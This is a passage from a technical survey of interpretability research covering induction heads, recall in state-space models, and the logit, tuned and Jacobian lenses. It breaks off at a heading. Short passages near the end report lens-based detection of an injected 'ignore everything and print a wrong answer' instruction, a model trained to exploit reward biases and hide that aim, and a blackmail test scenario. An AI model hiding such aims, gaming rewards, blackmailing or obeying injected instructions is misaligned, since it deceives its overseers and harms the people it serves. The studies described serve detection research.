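This is the sum that Kohonen's memory computes when it stores a chain. One H3 layer can therefore perform a task that takes two attention layers. On ordinary web text, H3's perplexity was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of similar size and 24.9 for S4D.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) make some of the state-space parameters depend on the current token, so the network can store information selectively. They trained two-layer networks on an induction task with 256 tokens. Mamba made no errors on sequences of about a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length. (Memory limits kept the attention models to 16,384 tokens.) Gu and Dao attribute the result to Mamba's ability to remember the relevant token and ignore everything in between. The test therefore measures how long Mamba can hold an association and leaves open how many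 it can hold at once.

Associative recall was already an old test, used for both the Neural Turing Machine and the fast-weight network. Interpretability research on trained transformers gave engineers a new reason to use it when designing architectures to replace transformers. Gu and Dao, citing Olsson and colleagues, describe the induction task as "surprisingly predictive of the in-context learning ability of LLMs."

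### Recall in ordinary text

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models, some with attention and some without, to find out how much recall matters outside such tests. Most of the models without attention used gated convolutions. A convolution mixes each position with earlier ones, using weights that depend only on distance, and a gate multiplies the result by another function of the input.

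Arora and colleagues picked out tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text, such as "Rice" in a second "Tim Rice". They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorised those. The remaining tokens are the ones an induction head should help with most. They made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between attention models and the others. Their share of the gap ranged from about 40 per cent for convolutions without gates to 100 per cent for RWKV, a recurrent design.

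Hyena, a gated-convolution model, had a perplexity of 5.00 on tokens that complete a repeated pair, compared with 2.16 for a slightly smaller attention model. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better, at 12.28 compared with 12.45. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters was worse at predicting the repeated pairs than an attention model with 70 million.

This was surprising because gated convolutions had passed the earlier recall tests. Those tests had only one query per sequence, always at the end, and used few distinct tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which a network reads "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then has to give the numbers paired with A, C, F, E and B in turn. Two-layer gated convolutions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only if their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens. Attention did so with 64 entries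 at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. The distance between a query and its match changes from text to text, which is a problem for a convolution with fixed weights.

Arora and colleagues then added attention to three layers of a convolutional model, applied only to tokens that had already appeared in the text. In a model with about 360 million parameters, perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a full transformer. When attention was applied to random tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94. This is stronger evidence than the breakdown by token because it shows that attention helps when applied where a match is possible.

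### Longer matches

Some kinds of in-context learning require more than finding one stored answer. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave networks 10 to 20 strings generated by a small random automaton, a set of rules for which symbols can follow one another. Each problem used a new automaton, so the networks had to work out its rules from the strings. Transformers did best. Most of the other networks did worse than simple counts of short sequences unless they had a very large training set. But every network except one learned plain associative recall from 5,000 examples.

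Akyürek and colleagues examined attention in an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, and the head in layer 5 attended to C in sequences of the form "A B C … A B". They called the layer 5 head an n-gram head, a version of the induction head that matches several tokens. Its attention didn't follow the hidden states of the automaton that generated the sequences, which it might have done if the model had inferred the true rules. A larger transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a three-symbol counting model than to the automaton's probabilities.

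They then built n-gram heads with fixed attention patterns and inserted them into other networks. Each head divides its attention equally among all the positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the last one, two or three tokens, which resembles the counting in PPM. Adding one-token heads to GLA, a recurrent network, raised its accuracy on the automaton task from 53 to 82 per cent. Adding two-token heads as well raised it to 93 per cent, the same as a transformer.

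The heads also reduced perplexity in language models with 340 million parameters, by 2.6 per cent in GLA, 4.2 per cent in RetNet (another recurrent design) and 6.7 per cent in a transformer. So after 7 billion tokens of training, even the transformer hadn't learned all the matching that would have helped it.

### How the other networks do it

A network can pass a recall test without using the same steps as an induction head. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examined the internal steps of small networks trained on associative recall. In a sequence such as "A 4 B 3", a transformer first moves information about A to the position of 4, as a previous-token head would. A network called Based does the same with a short convolution, which combines information from each position with information from a few positions before it.

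Mamba at first seemed to skip this step, but in nearly all the successful versions, its short convolution moved information about both A and 4 to the position of B. The paper counts this as induction because the network still links each item to its answer before any query arrives. This definition is looser than the one for transformers, and only one version of Mamba moved the information in the usual way.

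*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal recall circuit in which Mamba extracts keys and queries and compresses them. Because Mamba's state has a fixed size, it can't keep an unlimited number of pairs distinct. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba recognises repeated patterns but needs longer contexts than transformers do before induction emerges. Its evidence for recognition is that Mamba's states are similar at matching positions, which doesn't prove that the network copies what came next.

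Hybrid models contain both attention and recurrent layers, so researchers can see which of them handles retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. When they kept just 15 per cent of the attention heads, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a less strict division in Qwen3.5. Removing attention harmed question answering that required retrieval more, while removing recurrent layers harmed general language modelling more.

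Recurrent layers trained alongside attention may have had little need to learn retrieval, so these results don't show that recurrent layers are incapable of it. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studied four hybrids with recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Replacing the memory in those layers with one that held a different fact made the new answer more likely in all four. But attention had normally already made the original answer much more likely than the new one, so the recurrent layers could change the probabilities but not usually which answer was most likely.

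Recurrent and attention layers may also share the work of a single retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues that the recurrent layers in a hybrid help to build the query that attention then uses. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes another two-step method, in which one head summarises each segment of a text and a later head selects among the summaries. This method retrieves information without using the induction rule, because it doesn't require a repeated token or a move to the next position.

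### Why one attention layer isn't enough

The earlier argument that induction takes two attention layers left out the effects of position. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a version that includes them. A one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m entries, and numbers stored to p bits can solve the task on sequences of n tokens only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows only with the logarithm of n.

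The proof uses a communication puzzle. Alice has a string of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them. If Alice can send a single message and doesn't know which bit Bob wants, she has to send at least k bits. Now suppose they build a sequence together. Alice supplies her bits, and Bob puts a 0 before each one, except that he puts "?" before the bit he wants and another "?" at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

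0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

A transformer that solves the induction task outputs 1 at the final "?", which is the bit Bob wanted. An attention head's output is a weighted average, which is one sum over tokens divided by another. In a single layer, Alice can compute her tokens' share of both sums without seeing Bob's tokens. She can send Bob these shares for all the heads in a message of length proportional to hmp, and he can finish the calculation. Since any method needs at least k bits, hmp must grow with k.

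This argument fails with a second layer. After a previous-token head acts, the vector at each of Alice's bits also contains information about Bob's symbol just before it, so Alice can no longer calculate her share alone. The smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues tested have the same effect in one layer.

The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with input length, so it doesn't by itself explain why small one-layer models fail in practice. With 12 heads, 768 entries and 16-bit numbers, hmp is about 147,000, while GPT-2's input is limited to 1,024 tokens. The theorem also covers only attention, and a single H3 layer avoids the limit by using its built-in shift. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two attention layers are enough however many preceding tokens the rule has to match.

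### What the prediction task demands

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on a task where the best strategy is known. Each sequence came from a new random Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. With k possible symbols, the best estimate that symbol j comes after symbol i is

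(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij counts how often j has followed i so far, and N_i counts how often anything has. The Neural Turing Machine's prediction task had almost the same formula, with ½ added to each count instead of 1. The correction matters less as the sequence gets longer, so an induction head that simply averages over its matches comes close to the best estimate.

The two-layer transformers learned this in stages. They first treated all symbols as equally likely, then predicted each symbol according to how common it was in the sequence, and finally switched quite suddenly to counting what had followed the current symbol earlier. By the end, the first layer contained a previous-token head and the second an induction head. One-layer transformers never made the final switch. The intermediate strategy seems to have slowed learning, since transformers learned much faster from chains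 in which a symbol's overall frequency didn't help predict it.

On this task, any network that predicts well has to use the counts of what followed each symbol, but different networks can store them differently. A transformer can look through the earlier tokens each time, while a recurrent network could keep a running tally, as the Neural Turing Machine did. This supports the view that the induction rule comes from the prediction problem, at least when the next symbol depends on the current one in a way the network has to learn from the sequence.

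PPM and the speech-recognition cache are better evidence that the rule is general than H3 and Mamba, because they predate the induction head, while the designers of H3 and Mamba already had the induction task in mind. If the rule is general, it can't be native to interpretability. The transformer's method, in which training turns one head into a source of shifted keys for another, is a better candidate for something native to the field. H3 and Mamba also link neighbouring tokens before a lookup, but with a shift or a short convolution instead of a second attention head.

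## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens read an unfinished prediction?

An induction head can explain how a transformer predicts a particular next token. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to middle-layer vectors to show at which layer that token becomes the leading prediction.

Let x be the stream at some position after layer ℓ, and let F_{ℓ+1}, …, F_L be what the remaining layers add to it. The model's own prediction is

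softmax(W_U · norm(x + F_{ℓ+1} + … + F_L))

where norm is the final layer normalisation. The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers would add:

softmax(W_U · norm(x))

Suppose a three-layer version of the toy model has a stream of two numbers. The normalisation divides both numbers by their root mean square, and the unembedding doubles the first to get the logit of "Lovelace" and the second to get the logit of "Quill". At the final "Ada", the stream after layer 1 is (7, 1). Layer 2 adds (0, 16) and layer 3 adds (0, 32).

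| After layer | Stream | Normalised | Logits | Probability of "Quill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (2.8, 0.4) | 8% |
| 2 | (7, 17) | (0.54, 1.31) | (1.08, 2.62) | 82% |
| 3 | (7, 49) | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.4, 2.8) | 92% |

"Quill" takes the lead at layer 2, and layer 3 only makes the prediction more confident.

### Guesses that form in the middle of GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2 model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes a word of roughly the right kind. The middle layers gave better guesses, which the later layers mostly refined. After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". The lens follows the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. After "model with 175", it gave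 "million" and later a comma, although the correct word was "billion".

The top token alone can hide progress, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the token that would eventually win. By the middle layers it was usually among the leading candidates. A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares whole distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · log₂(p(w)/q(w))

Here p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the toy model it is 2.9 bits after layer 1 and 0.05 bits after layer 2. In GPT-2 it dropped suddenly at the first layer, then fell smoothly through most of the network.

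That drop puzzled nostalgebraist. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, so applying the lens to the embedding gives nearly all the probability to the input token. The next token is rarely a repeat of the current one, so the layers have to lower the input token's probability at some point. After a single layer, the vectors already looked much more like the final output than like the input, though one might expect a gradual change. nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 turns its inputs into predictions almost at once and uses the remaining layers to refine them.

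After readers commented, nostalgebraist softened this claim in an addendum. KL divergence isn't a distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the result, so a big move towards the output needn't be an equally big move away from the input. When nostalgebraist measured against the input instead, the jump was much smaller. Input tokens were no longer ranked first, but they often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the vectors still held some trace of them.

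### The word "plasma"

Another test text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continued "Other times, when people say", after which GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma". The lens, however, showed "plasma" ranked poorly until the very last layers, where it reached the top. In a text that kept repeating itself, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after several rounds.

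*interpreting GPT* appeared more than a year before Elhage and colleagues described the induction circuit. It gives a simple rule that would have produced the right answer, to keep repeating if the input seems to be repeating. But nostalgebraist took the late appearance of "plasma" as a sign that the model recovered the pattern some other way, and admitted in the comments to having "no idea" how.

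Induction heads offer an explanation. A head at the second "say" can attend to the first "plasma", and its OV circuit can read the token from directions that the unembedding doesn't read, so the head may be able to copy a token that the lens doesn't show. But nostalgebraist found that the first "plasma" stayed unusually visible in later layers, and guessed that models preserve rare tokens for copying. "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were less well preserved, which counted against this guess.

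For the same reason, the lens can't show exactly which layer copied "plasma". It shows the layer at which "plasma" became readable as a prediction, but an earlier head may have already copied it in some other form. nostalgebraist recorded the behaviour that induction heads explain, but didn't look for the responsible head and so didn't discover induction heads.

### Why it works on GPT-2 and fails elsewhere

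The logit lens makes sense only if the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one, and nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect this. Residual connections preserve the coordinates unless there is some reason to change them. Most developers also train transformers with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Ten changes of size 1 add 10 to the penalty, while one change of size 10 adds 100, so training favours many small changes over one large one.

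These are only tendencies, and there were soon exceptions in other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar to GPT-3. A modified version, which passed the middle vector through the model's last layer before the unembedding, helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which even this version gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The early disappearance of the input in GPT-2 therefore doesn't generalize to all transformers.

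Belrose and colleagues identified two likely causes. First, the later layers' additions may not average out to zero. If the last layer always subtracts 5 from some entry, the earlier layers can leave that entry 5 too high, and a lens that skips the last layer will misread it. Second, the coordinates drift. Belrose and colleagues compared how the stream's entries vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, and found that the patterns were less alike the further apart the layers were. The handful of extreme coordinates that *BERT Busters* described make this worse, because they are spread unevenly across layers.

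Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens was biased. Suppose it gives "the" an average probability of 20 per cent over a large body of text, while the model's final average is 5 per cent. Even before reading a particular sentence, we know that the figure for "the" will probably fall in later layers. Part of the apparent change in the prediction is just the correction of a constant error. They measured this bias as the KL divergence between the two sets of averages. In GPT-Neo it was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differed from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

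### Training a correction for each layer

In the tuned lens, each layer has its own learned matrix A and constant vector b:

TunedLens_ℓ(x) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x + b_ℓ)

Suppose a model's middle layers store the score for "Quill" in the first entry of a vector and the score for "Lovelace" in the second, while the final layer uses the opposite order. The middle layers also add 5 to the first entry, and a later layer always subtracts it. If the true scores are 3 for "Quill" and 1 for "Lovelace", the middle vector is (8, 1). If we ignore normalisation and treat the entries as logits, the logit lens reads the 8 as the score for "Lovelace" and gives it a probability of 99.9 per cent. A tuned lens could learn a matrix that swaps the entries, giving (1, 8), and then add a learned constant of (0, −5). The result is (1, 3), which gives "Quill" a probability of 88 per cent.

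Belrose and colleagues left the model's weights fixed and trained A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Each A started as the identity matrix, so training began from the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses needed less than an hour on eight graphics processors. The lens is also small because it reuses the model's own unembedding. For the largest GPT-2, A is a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix with about 2.6 million entries. Some earlier probes used a separate unembedding for each layer, which would each have about 80 million entries.

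The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B. It also had much less bias, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model that other developers fine-tuned from LLaMA. Din and colleagues proposed a fairly similar method at about the same time.

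### Reading the prediction or forecasting it

A trained readout, like a probe, can learn to extract information that is present in a hidden vector but that the model never uses. This is an old objection to probes, and Belrose and colleagues partly answered it by training the tuned lens to match the model's own final distribution, not the correct next token. Learning facts about the text that the model doesn't express in its output therefore doesn't reduce the lens's training loss.

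"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also reports a causal test. For a given layer, the researchers searched for the direction whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then for the most important direction perpendicular to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the vector's component along it with its average over many texts. They then removed the same directions from the model itself and measured how much its final output changed. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

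In a second experiment, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens's and the model's outputs changed in the same way, as well as by similar amounts. They replaced the part of the hidden vector lying along the lens's ten most important directions with the corresponding part from an unrelated text. If this raised the lens's probability for "dog", it should also raise the model's. Agreement was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

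These tests are good evidence that the lens reads directions the model uses, but weaker evidence that the model has already formed the prediction the lens displays. A lens trained to predict the model's final answer could learn to detect early signs of that answer and display it before the model has computed it. Neither the choice of target nor the causal test rules this out, because the early signs may well affect the model's output.

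*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model had to arrive at "red" by way of "Mars", the logit lens gave unreadable fragments until about 58 per cent of the way through the network, and showed "Mars" and then "red" only in later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent onwards and skipped "Mars". "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's rankings, but predictions of the output ranked above such intermediate steps.

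They also found that the tuned lens's advantage in roughly the first third of the network came almost entirely from its constant, b. Without b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. The constant can lower perplexity by favouring common tokens, but it is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any particular one. If the same is true of the models Belrose and colleagues studied, the perplexity results overstate how much the tuned lens reads from early layers.

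### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed a lens that also applies a matrix at each layer but doesn't train it to match the output. They measure how small changes in a middle vector affect the final one. If raising the first entry by 0.1 raises the second entry of the final vector by 0.2, the corresponding number is 2. A table of these numbers is called a Jacobian. They average it over 1,000 texts and apply the result, J, before the usual readout:

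JacobianLens_ℓ(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ x))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The average also includes effects on the final vectors at later positions, so a word can score highly because the model is more likely to use it at some point, even if it isn't the next token.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". They applied the lens partway through "crookedly", where the next token was "edly". It showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and switched to "edly" only in the last few layers. This model's middle layers therefore held more than a rough guess at the next token. This is evidence against nostalgebraist's speculation as a general rule, though *interpreting GPT* had already noted that the logit lens shows only some of what the vectors contain.

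Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known intermediate concept, then checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. They also compared the lenses on ordinary next-token prediction.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction before the unembedding | none | matrix and constant trained to match the final prediction | average effect on the current and later final vectors |
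| Finding intermediate concepts | second | worst | best |
| Matching the model's next-token prediction | second in most layers | best | worst in most layers |

The tuned lens comes closest to the model's final answer, so it is the best at reading an unfinished prediction in the literal sense. But even the uncorrected logit lens was better at reading the intermediate concepts that lead to that answer. This test was bound to disadvantage the tuned lens, since none of the concepts was the model's predicted output. In two of the six sets, the next token was just a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens found almost none of the concepts.

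The Jacobian lens also did best in causal tests. On prompts with several reasoning steps, removing its directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Some advantage is to be expected, because Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from effects on the output. They also ran these comparisons themselves. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

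### How researchers use the readouts

The logit lens remains popular because it needs no training. Kongmanee (2025) used it in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* to study how a small 12-layer GPT-2 answers questions from three or five documents. Kongmanee recorded the layer at which the correct token first became the top prediction and the layer from which it stayed on top. The gap between these layers was wider on average when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at either end. This result is preliminary and comes from one old model. Kongmanee cautions that a poor reading doesn't mean the answer is absent from a layer, since a probe might still recover it.

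Researchers have also multiplied the unembedding with things other than hidden vectors, including a model's weights, the directions that sparse autoencoders find, and vectors added to steer a model. Gurnee and colleagues cite work in which Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the unstated intermediate step in a question, then changed the model's answer by altering that step.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens could detect an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They gave Pythia 12B prompts from nine tasks, with and without the instruction, and checked whether the lens's readings across the layers looked abnormal when it was present. Detection was nearly perfect on five tasks. But a simpler method, which measured how unusual the middle-layer vector was without decoding it, did just as well on those five and better on two of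 the others.

Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its training rewards and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions, the Jacobian lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens. Neither word appeared in the top 25 for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or with the logit lens at the same positions.

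All three lenses can show only single tokens. In another test scenario, where the model could choose blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext", which begin "blackmail" and presumably "extortion". To recover whole words, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden vectors from passages where a given word was about to appear. This version showed "blackmail", but it sometimes showed the final answer early, as the tuned lens does.

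## Who read hidden layers with the output layer before the logit lens?

In January 2020, seven months before *interpreting GPT*, Kao, Wu and colleagues at National Taiwan University applied BERT's output layer to vectors from all its layers, without any further training (*Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers*). BERT learns to fill in missing words, and during training its output layer receives vectors only from the last layer.

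They used unmasked sentences, took the top-scoring token at each position, and counted how often it matched the input token. They tested two sizes of BERT and four of ALBERT, a variant whose layers share the same weights. On sentences from film reviews, the readout recovered more than 80 per cent of the tokens at the middle layers of most models. It did worse on the embeddings, which come before the first layer, and on BERT-large, especially in the early layers.

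One test sentence was "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements." At the embeddings of a 12-layer model, "and" came out as "trix" and "of" as "fine". At layers 8 and 9, the whole sentence was right. But at layer 12, which the output layer normally reads, "bittersweet" had become "sadseet" and "it" had gone. The token just after the marker that opens the text was right only 59 per cent of the time on average, and Kao and colleagues did not explain why. Perhaps the last layer replaces some words with guesses from context, since "sad" would suit a film review, but one example is very weak evidence.

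Skip connections carry each token's embedding forward, which could help explain the high scores, but they aren't enough to guarantee a readable middle layer. Kao and colleagues pointed out that BERT-large has skip connections too, yet its early layers were much harder to read. Skip connections may still be necessary for a readable middle layer.

### Running layers twice

Kao and colleagues inferred that each layer changes its input very little, and tested this by repeating some layers. If a layer reduces the correct token's lead over the next-highest token by 0.5, running it twice reduces the lead by about 1, so a token that leads by 3 still ranks first. If the layer made a large change that should happen only once, running it twice would probably produce nonsense.

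BERT-base still recovered most tokens with several of its early layers repeated. ALBERT-large did so even when extended from 24 layers to 50, but accuracy dropped sooner in the two largest ALBERT models. Both tests record only the top-ranked token, so a layer could write a great deal in directions that the output layer doesn't read without affecting the result. The tests show that a token's identity survives in the directions the output layer reads, but not that the layers barely change their input.

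The researchers also fine-tuned the deeper models on other tasks. One extra layer raised BERT-base's F1 score on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, from 76.1 to 76.8, and seven extra layers raised ALBERT-large's from 84.8 to 85.4. They trained each deeper model only once and compared it with an average of three ordinary runs. They chose which 13-layer BERT to report after seeing the results, so luck may account for some of the small gains.

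### Reconstructing a word and predicting one

Kao and colleagues' readout is the same operation as the logit lens, but the results mean different things because BERT and GPT-2 have different outputs. Given the complete sentence about the film, BERT should output "mix" at the position of "mix", while GPT-2 predicts the next token there, which might be "of".

BERT can therefore get a complete sentence right by leaving every word alone. GPT-2 has to replace the current token with a prediction of the next one, so a good guess at a middle layer means the model has already done some of that work. A closer equivalent would have been to hide "mix" from BERT and note the layer at which the readout first produced it. Kao and colleagues used complete sentences because BERT's practical tasks do. They anticipated the technique, but not the discovery that a model's middle layers hold sensible guesses about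 a token it hasn't seen. Their result is more like the logit lens's readings of BLOOM, which often just returned the input token.

Kao and colleagues applied the output layer to a trained model's hidden layers to find out what those layers do, so their paper is a precedent for both the method and the purpose of the logit lens. Jastrzębski and colleagues had also applied the final classifier to hidden layers in ResNets in 2017. Both papers count as interpretability, so they only show that the technique appeared earlier within the field.

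Researchers still use the logit lens, though with some caution. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies it after each pass of looped transformers, which run their vectors through the same layers several times. It notes that a high score for an intermediate answer doesn't establish that the model uses that answer later. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, reads only the last ten layers. Earlier layers weren't trained to work directly with the output layer, so their readings can be poorly calibrated.

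### Exits trained with the network

Engineers had already built networks whose middle layers did get that training. In 2014 Lee and colleagues introduced deeply supervised nets, which *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes as having a classifier on every hidden layer. Training minimised the sum of all the losses:

total loss = L_final + L₁ + L₂ + …

The extra losses give early layers a training signal that doesn't travel back through the whole network. GoogLeNet, an image network of the same period, had extra classifiers at only two middle layers. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) treats GoogLeNet as a special case of deep supervision, and warns that simple classifiers on hidden layers can make very deep networks less accurate. These classifiers are there to help with training, so engineers can remove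 them afterwards.

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, kept them to save computation. An image leaves their network at the first exit that gives a confident enough answer. They measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

In their version of LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, an image could leave at an early exit if the entropy of the prediction there was below 0.025. If the first exit gives "7" a probability of 99.9 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits, the entropy is 0.010 and the image leaves. If "7" gets only 99 per cent, the entropy is 0.078 and the image continues. About 94 per cent of the digits left at the first exit, and the network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor with no loss of accuracy.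 A 110-layer ResNet with early exits ran 1.9 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 per cent.

Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, put exits in a translation model. After each of the six blocks that write the translation, the model can choose a word from

p_n = softmax(W_n h_n)

where h_n is the vector after block n. In their English–French model all six exits used the same matrix W, which makes this the logit lens's formula, leaving aside normalisation. But training minimised the average loss over all the exits, so it pushed the early blocks towards vectors that W could read. On German–English, where each exit had its own matrix, stopping after the third block gave a BLEU score of 35.8, compared with 36.2 after the sixth. (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation.)

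The shared-matrix version is a precedent for multiplying hidden layers by the output matrix, but not for using that multiplication to explain an ordinary network. Its exits were trained to predict, so a good guess from one shows that the training worked. GPT-2 was trained only on its final output, so finding that its middle layers were readable was a discovery about GPT-2.

Interpretability researchers later used the reasoning behind early exits. If easy examples need fewer layers, the layer at which a prediction settles should measure difficulty. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying the tuned lens to Pythia 12B, which has no trained exits. For each question, they found the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing and the point in training after which the model's own answer stopped changing. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks reported, with rank correlations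 from 0.16 to 0.66.

### New classifiers and reused weights

Interpretability researchers also had a way to read hidden layers without altering the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's vectors and blocked the training signal from reaching the network. They compared these probes to thermometers at different points in a system. In a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the probes' error fell from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last. They acknowledged a similar 2011 study, in which Montavon and colleagues fitted classifiers to each layer after a nonlinear form of principal component analysis.

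A probe has its own weights, so it can succeed even where the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network with random weights, and on handwritten digits the error still fell from 8 to 2 per cent between the input and the later layers. The network's own output layer was also random at that stage, so its predictions would have been no better than chance. Reusing the output layer avoids this problem but misses anything stored in a form that layer can't decode.

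Probes can also find information that a model has no way to output. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken, Winter and colleagues trained two-layer classifiers on BERT's vectors to see where it distinguished relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The distinction was strongest in the higher layers of models they had fine-tuned to answer questions. An output layer that scores vocabulary tokens has no entry for "relevant fact", so it couldn't have shown this directly.

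Class activation maps, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, reuse a network's final weights. They work on image networks that end by averaging each feature over the whole image and multiplying the averages by a set of weights for each class. To make a map, we skip the averaging and apply a class's weights at every position.

Suppose an image has four positions and the network has two features, stripes and grass. Stripes have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, grass has 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the weights for "zebra" are 3 and 0.5. The map is

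3 · (4, 0, 0, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 0, 2, 2) = (12, 0, 1, 1)

These numbers average 3.5, the network's score for "zebra", and the 12 shows that most of the evidence came from the first position. This is an untrained readout meant to explain the network's output, and it is five years older than the logit lens. But it compares positions within one late layer, while the logit lens compares layers. It divides the final score into parts, much as we can attribute part of a logit to one attention head, and doesn't show what the network would have answered at an earlier layer.

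### Decoders moved through time

Neuroscientists have applied one readout to different moments of processing rather than different layers. In temporal generalisation, a method that King and Dehaene set out in 2014, researchers record brain activity while someone looks at pictures of, say, faces and houses. They train a classifier on the activity at one moment, such as 200 milliseconds after a picture appears, to distinguish faces from houses, and then test it at every other moment.

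Training a classifier at each moment and testing it at every moment gives a square table of accuracies. If classifiers work only near the moment they were trained on, the information probably passes through a series of different activity patterns. If a classifier trained at 200 milliseconds still works at 600, a similar pattern has lasted or returned.

Belrose and colleagues made the same kind of table for the layers of Pythia 12B, measuring how much the loss rose when they applied each layer's tuned lens to every other layer. The loss tended to rise more between layers with less similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78). The table wasn't symmetrical, because moving a lens from a layer with extreme coordinates to one without them raised the loss more than the reverse. The logit lens corresponds to a single row of the table, since it applies the final layer's readout to every other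 layer.

Neuroscientists build their own classifier, whereas the unembedding is part of the model. The classifier's success shows that information is present, but not that the brain reads it in the same way. The brain recordings also come from the same sensors throughout, while a transformer's coordinates can drift from layer to layer. Temporal generalisation is a precedent from outside interpretability for testing one fixed readout at different stages, but not for using the system's own output layer as that readout.

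### The nearest relative of the tuned lens

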